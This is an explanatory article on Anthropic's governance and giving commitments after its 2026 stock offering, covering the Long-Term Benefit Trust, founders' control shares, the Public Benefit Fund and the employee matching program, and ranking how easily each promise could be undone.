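Anthropic set aside some of its stock for public benefit while politicians in Washington were debating whether the public should own part of the AI companies. It announced its Public Benefit Fund on October 18, 2026, published the prospectus for its stock offering eight days later, and began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. At the closing price on November 23, the fund's shares, the founders' and employees' pledges, and the company's match for employee gifts were together worth about $263 billion. Most of that stock still belongs to Anthropic or to the people who pledged it.

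Anthropic has always been a business, so it had no charitable assets to account for when it sold shares to the public. All of its promises are voluntary, but some would be much harder to take back than others.

### Who elects the board

Two special shares determine control of Anthropic, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills four of the seven board seats through its Class T share. Shareholders vote on the other three, but a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1 percent of that vote through its Class F share, so the founders can fill those seats alone if they agree.

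Class A shares, which trade on Nasdaq, together have the other 49.9 percent of the vote, however many Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. If Class A splits 60 to 40 for a candidate, so does the founders' 50.1 percent, and the candidate wins. The founders' share ends once fewer than three of them have remained at Anthropic for 90 days.

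*Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that a founder can stay in that company by keeping 2 percent of the Class A shares they held at the offering. Each founder has about 240 million shares, so 4.8 million would be enough. If all seven gave away 80 percent of their stock, they would own about 2 percent of Anthropic and still control the general vote. This low threshold removes one reason for a founder to put off giving, but it also leaves investors with controlling shareholders with little of their own money at stake.

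Neither special share carries any right to money. If Anthropic paid $10 billion in dividends, the trust would receive nothing, and the founders would receive only the dividends on their ordinary shares. The trust can affect how much money is set aside for the public only indirectly, by electing most of the directors who decide whether the Public Benefit Fund grows.

### The trustees and their majority

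The trust has five places for trustees, one of them empty at the time of the offering. Lichtenberg lists the four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell.
- Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
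- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October 2026.

Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the resulting trust looks suited to good corporate governance rather than AI safety. That may be a weakness when the board has to judge a dangerous model, but Shah's experience at GiveWell is directly relevant to decisions about giving money away.

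The trust's majority has sometimes been weaker in practice than on paper. The original design let the trustees elect a growing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They have been able to elect four since February 2026. But Jay Kreps, one of the directors, resigned in May, and the trustees had not filled his seat by October 7, according to a forum post by loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

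The new charter contains a similar risk. Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. If that approval were refused and the seat stayed empty, the board would again be divided three to three.

### Who could overrule the trust

Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The Swiss article *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) calls the trust opaque and able to stop company decisions. The trustees can stop decisions only through the directors they elect, who owe their duties to the company.

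Before the offering, shareholders could not convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. In a forum post, the user loops inferred that any way to bypass the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Loops urged Anthropic to publish that agreement, along with a voting agreement that might limit the trust's choice of directors.

At the offering Anthropic also created Class E stock for employees other than the founders. It carries no money and votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. With the rules of Delaware law on public benefit corporations, control divides roughly as follows:

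| Decision | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Electing four of the seven directors | The trust, with an additional approval for one seat |
| Electing the other three | The founders |
| Giving up public benefit status | The board and the founders, unless the charter requires more |
| Overruling the trust | The founders and the employees |
| Adding shares to the Public Benefit Fund | The board |

The trust therefore restrains the founders only as long as employees won't side with them. At OpenAI in November 2023, nearly all employees supported the chief executive against the board that had dismissed him. Anthropic's employees own a great deal of its stock, so they would have a financial reason to side with the founders if the trust's directors made a decision that lowered the share price.

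There is a good argument for allowing the trust to be overruled, because the trustees choose their own successors and nobody could otherwise remove a group of trustees who did the job badly. Requiring the consent of both founders and employees also protects the trust from either group acting alone. Stokel-Walker (2026) asks in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who can say no when the company's mission and its commercial interests collide. The trust's directors can, but founders and employees acting together could overrule the trust.

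Control will change as founders leave. Once the founders' share of control ends, Class A shareholders will elect three directors on their own, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company.

Outside investors have little formal power. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the stock and Google 13.4 percent, both in nonvoting shares. But Google and other suppliers have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. A supplier can have influence without a vote, as Microsoft did during OpenAI's crisis, but Zinner cautions that the existence of these contract rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

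### How the Public Benefit Fund could grow

Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into the fund, equal to 5 percent of the company on June 30, 2026, counting shares that Anthropic had committed to issue later. Shareholders still had to approve the plan on October 21, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). In the prospectus five days later, Anthropic reported the shares as contributed.

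The offering then diluted the fund's stake to about 4.7 percent. This figure is based on about 18 billion shares, the number implied by a price of $83 a share and a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. If the fund sells its nonvoting shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they become Class A shares with one vote each.

The baseline for the board's optional additions, 2 percent of the company for each 50 percent rise in value, is the offering price of $83, according to a TechCrunch report that Canelakes cites. On that basis, the first addition would work like this:

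1. The share price reaches $124.50, and the company is worth about $2.25 trillion.
2. The fund's original shares are now worth about $105 billion.
3. The board may add about 360 million shares, worth $45 billion.
4. If it does, the fund has about $150 billion of stock. Each other shareholder's percentage falls by about a fiftieth.

The company would have gained $750 billion in value since the offering, so the addition would give the fund 6 percent of that gain, on top of the rise in its original shares. That 6 percent is more generous than the Windfall Clause's illustrative rates for annual profits below about $1.2 trillion, although the Windfall Clause takes a share of profits rather than of a company's value.

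The later steps are less clear. A "50 percent rise" could mean half of the original $83 each time, or half of whatever price triggered the last addition. If the board made every addition, and leaving aside dilution, the fund's stake would be:

| Share price | Every step is $41.50 | Every step is 50% above the last |
|---|---|---|
| $124.50 | 7% | 7% |
| $249 | 13% | 9% |
| $830 | 41% | 15% |

The published wording fits the first reading better, but other shareholders would probably not have accepted the prospect of giving up 41 percent of the company. At $830 a share, Anthropic would be worth about $15 trillion, and the two readings would differ by about $3.9 trillion.

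It is also unclear how long the price must stay above a milestone. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading and closed at $97.17, so a rule based on the price at a single moment would be much easier to satisfy than one based on an average over months. If the test uses the company's total value instead of its share price, Anthropic could reach a milestone partly by selling new shares. Anthropic says it will disclose more about the milestones in the coming months.

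These details matter less than the word "may", because it lets the board add nothing even if the share price passes every milestone. Nobody would then have a claim against the board.

### A fund the company owns

Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic alone owns, so Anthropic can ordinarily direct the fund's spending, change its rules and close it, unless it has written limits into the fund's documents. It has not yet said who will oversee the fund or choose the recipients.

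Moving shares into the fund has changed little for anyone so far. Anthropic could always have created new shares and given them to charity. Instead, it gave new shares to its own subsidiary, which keeps them inside the company. Other shareholders bear the cost when the fund sells the shares or gives them away. Anthropic has earmarked the $74 billion but has not yet given any of it up.

Because Anthropic owns the fund, a business that bought Anthropic would also get the fund. If the fund sold shares for $10 billion and Anthropic went bankrupt before the fund had spent the cash, Anthropic's creditors could claim whatever the fund had left after its own debts. They would ordinarily have no claim on cash that belonged to an independent charity.

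The OpenAI Foundation is such a charity, although most of its directors also sit on the company's board:

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the shares | The Foundation itself | A company that Anthropic owns |
| Stake | About 26% in October 2025 | About 4.7% after the offering |
| Who directs spending | The Foundation's directors | Anthropic |
| Power over the company | Appoints the company's directors | None |
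| How the company could get the shares back | By paying fair value | By its own decision, unless the fund's documents prevent it |
| Attorney general's role | Oversees the Foundation as a charity | Limited, unless the shares count as charitable property |

OpenAI's nonprofit received its shares in exchange for valuable rights, so the public can ask whether the shares were a fair price for those rights. That comparison isn't possible for Anthropic's fund, because the fund didn't replace an earlier claim.

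#### Could an attorney general step in?

California's attorney general could hold the fund accountable as a charitable trustee only by showing that it accepted the shares for charitable purposes. Anthropic's public announcement that it was dedicating stock to the public good would support that argument. But Anthropic gave the shares to a company it owns and kept control of them, which would weaken the argument. "Public benefit" is also broader than "charitable" and could include payments or investments that no charity could legally make.

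The position would change once the fund gave money to a charity, which the attorney general could then supervise. Until then, an attorney general would have a difficult case for stopping Anthropic from taking the shares back. Shareholders could sue over other matters, but they would gain if Anthropic took the shares back.

The trust may protect the fund better. The directors it appoints are a majority of the board, and they could refuse to let the company close the fund or use its shares for something else. But that would be up to their judgment as directors, and nothing published so far requires them to protect the fund.

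### The case for flexibility

Anthropic says the fund will have "increased flexibility and scale", as AsiaOne's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports. According to Sataua, it could support nonprofits or pay specific groups of people directly, and could help workers affected by AI.

An LLC has advantages for this. Charities can spend money only on charitable purposes, which makes it hard to pay people who have lost their jobs but are not poor. A private foundation would also face the 5 percent spending rule and the limit on large holdings that led to two Blue Cross foundations in California.

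The lack of a spending rule is a drawback for the people the fund is meant to help. With a stake of $74 billion, a 5 percent rule would require about $3.7 billion in spending a year. Anthropic's fund could spend nothing for a decade without breaking any rule.

But a flexible fund does not have to belong to the company. The California HealthCare Foundation had similar freedom as a social welfare organization, and its board was separate from WellPoint's. If Anthropic had set up an independent organization of that kind, Anthropic's board could not have taken the shares back.

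Anthropic could answer that it is entitled to decide how to give away its own property. Few donors would hand $74 billion to a new, independent board before that board had a plan or any staff. That is a good reason for the company to keep control for a year or two, but not forever. A deadline for transferring the shares to an independent body would prevent permanent control without rushing the spending.

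The timing of the announcement is another reason for caution. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, notes that Anthropic was preparing a record stock offering while the public was becoming more negative about AI. A company in that position gains goodwill as soon as it announces a fund, even if the fund never pays out. The publicity also makes the promise harder to break, since trying to take back the shares would damage the company's reputation.

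### The founders' 80 percent

The founders' pledge covers 80 percent of each founder's equity in Anthropic. In the October announcement, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), Anthropic said the founders had made the pledge when they started the company. Amodei returned to the subject in a January 2026 essay that warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and Anthropic repeated the pledge in its prospectus.

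The founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion. Sataua valued the pledged shares at $79 billion at the last private price. They were worth $112 billion at the offering price and about $118 billion at the close on November 23.

Anthropic calls the pledges voluntary and revocable in the prospectus, and the founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. A founder who decided to give away 20 percent instead of 80 would not break a contract. If a founder died before giving, the shares would pass to whoever the founder had named in a will. A court would be unlikely to enforce a pledge, because no charity could reasonably rely on a promise that names no recipient and that the giver has called revocable.

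The founders also have wide discretion over what counts as giving, and may use charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds. A founder could fulfill the pledge in full by moving shares to a foundation that the founder runs. That would still be a large step, because the shares would become charitable assets and the attorney general could supervise the foundation, but a working charity might wait years for any of the money.

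The founders can't sell most of their stock yet because of a lockup, an agreement not to sell for a time after the offering. It lasts up to 365 days from November 18 but can end earlier, after the company's results for the third quarter of 2027. Part of their stock may become available after about 180 days.

Much of the evidence on how serious the pledge is will therefore come in 2027. A founder who wanted to make it binding sooner could sign an agreement with a charity to transfer a fixed number of shares on the day the lockup ends.

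### Employee gifts and the company's match

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a program in which the company matches the shares they pledge. The company adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee gives and one for each share a newer employee gives, according to plan documents that Canelakes cites. At the November 23 price, a longer-serving employee's gift of 1,000 shares would be worth $87,640, and the company's 3,000 shares would bring the total to $350,560.

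TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock when the share price was about $95, which the company would match with about $53 billion in stock. That is an average of 2.3 company shares for each employee share, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher matching rate.

The match is probably the most dependable of the company's promises to give more. Anthropic has put the rates in writing, and employees who gave away their own shares expecting a match would have a strong argument if the company refused to pay. They would also notice at once and could tell their colleagues, whereas no member of the public has a comparable interest in the Public Benefit Fund. The plan's terms determine how far Anthropic could change the program for future gifts.

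Most employees can't act on their pledges yet. Their lockup lasts 180 days but could end sooner, after results for the first quarter of 2027. Money they give through donor-advised funds may not reach a working charity quickly, because those funds have no minimum annual payout.

### What Anthropic has promised and what it has given

The following table uses the share price of $87.64 on November 23. The employee figures rest on TechCrunch's estimates.

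| Promise | Shares | Value | Where the shares are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $74 billion | In a company that Anthropic owns |
| Founders' pledges | 1.35 billion | $118 billion | Mostly with the founders |
| Employees' pledges | 240 million | $21 billion | With employees or in donor-advised funds |
| Company match | 560 million | $49 billion | Due from Anthropic as employees give |

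Together these come to about 3 billion shares, or nearly 18 percent of the company in June. Anthropic said in October that "roughly 20%" of its shares would be dedicated to the public good. The difference may be due to rounding, or employees may have pledged more than TechCrunch estimated.

All these values move with Anthropic's share price. Canelakes calculated that the fund, the employee pledges and the match lost $12 billion in value between November 19 and November 23. Anyone who hopes to receive this money has a financial interest in Anthropic's growth, as the OpenAI Foundation has in OpenAI's.

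The gifts that have reached charities are much smaller. In November, Anthropic promised Bay Area nonprofits $50 million through 2027, via a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, according to Canelakes. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter, the charity GLIDE and a firefighters' toy program. A spokesperson said none of that money came from the Public Benefit Fund.

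Anthropic has made two larger commitments, $200 million to study and respond to AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for Claude Corps, which places people early in their careers at nonprofits to help those organizations use AI. Claude Corps may serve the nonprofits well, but it also introduces potential customers to AI, so part of its benefit goes to the company. The same is true of the job training that critics of the OpenAI Foundation object to.

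### Ranking the promises

From hardest to easiest to undo, Anthropic's promises are:

| Rank | Promise | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Money or shares that a charity or donor-advised fund has received | Ordinarily nobody |
| 2 | The trust's right to elect four directors | The founders and the employees together |
| 3 | The match on gifts employees have already made | Anthropic, at the risk of claims by its staff |
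| 4 | The 846.8 million shares in the Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, unless the fund's documents prevent it |
| 5 | The founders' pledges | Each founder, alone |
| 6 | Further shares for the Public Benefit Fund | The board, by doing nothing |

The order of the middle ranks is debatable. The match could belong above the trust if the plan gives employees a firm contract, since founders and employees can change the trust without breaking any agreement. The fund ranks above the founders' pledges because the board would have to deliberately reclaim the shares, which a listed company would find hard to do unnoticed, while a founder could break the pledge just by never giving.

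The trust ranks high but pays the public nothing. The founders' pledges are worth more than the fund, the employee pledges or the match, but rank near the bottom.

Anthropic could easily raise the fund's rank by changing its documents so that shares could return to the company only with the trustees' written consent. The board could then no longer reclaim them alone. The trustees have no shares of their own, so they would gain nothing by agreeing. The founders and employees could still overrule the trust, but they would have to do so openly and for a purpose that would be hard to defend.
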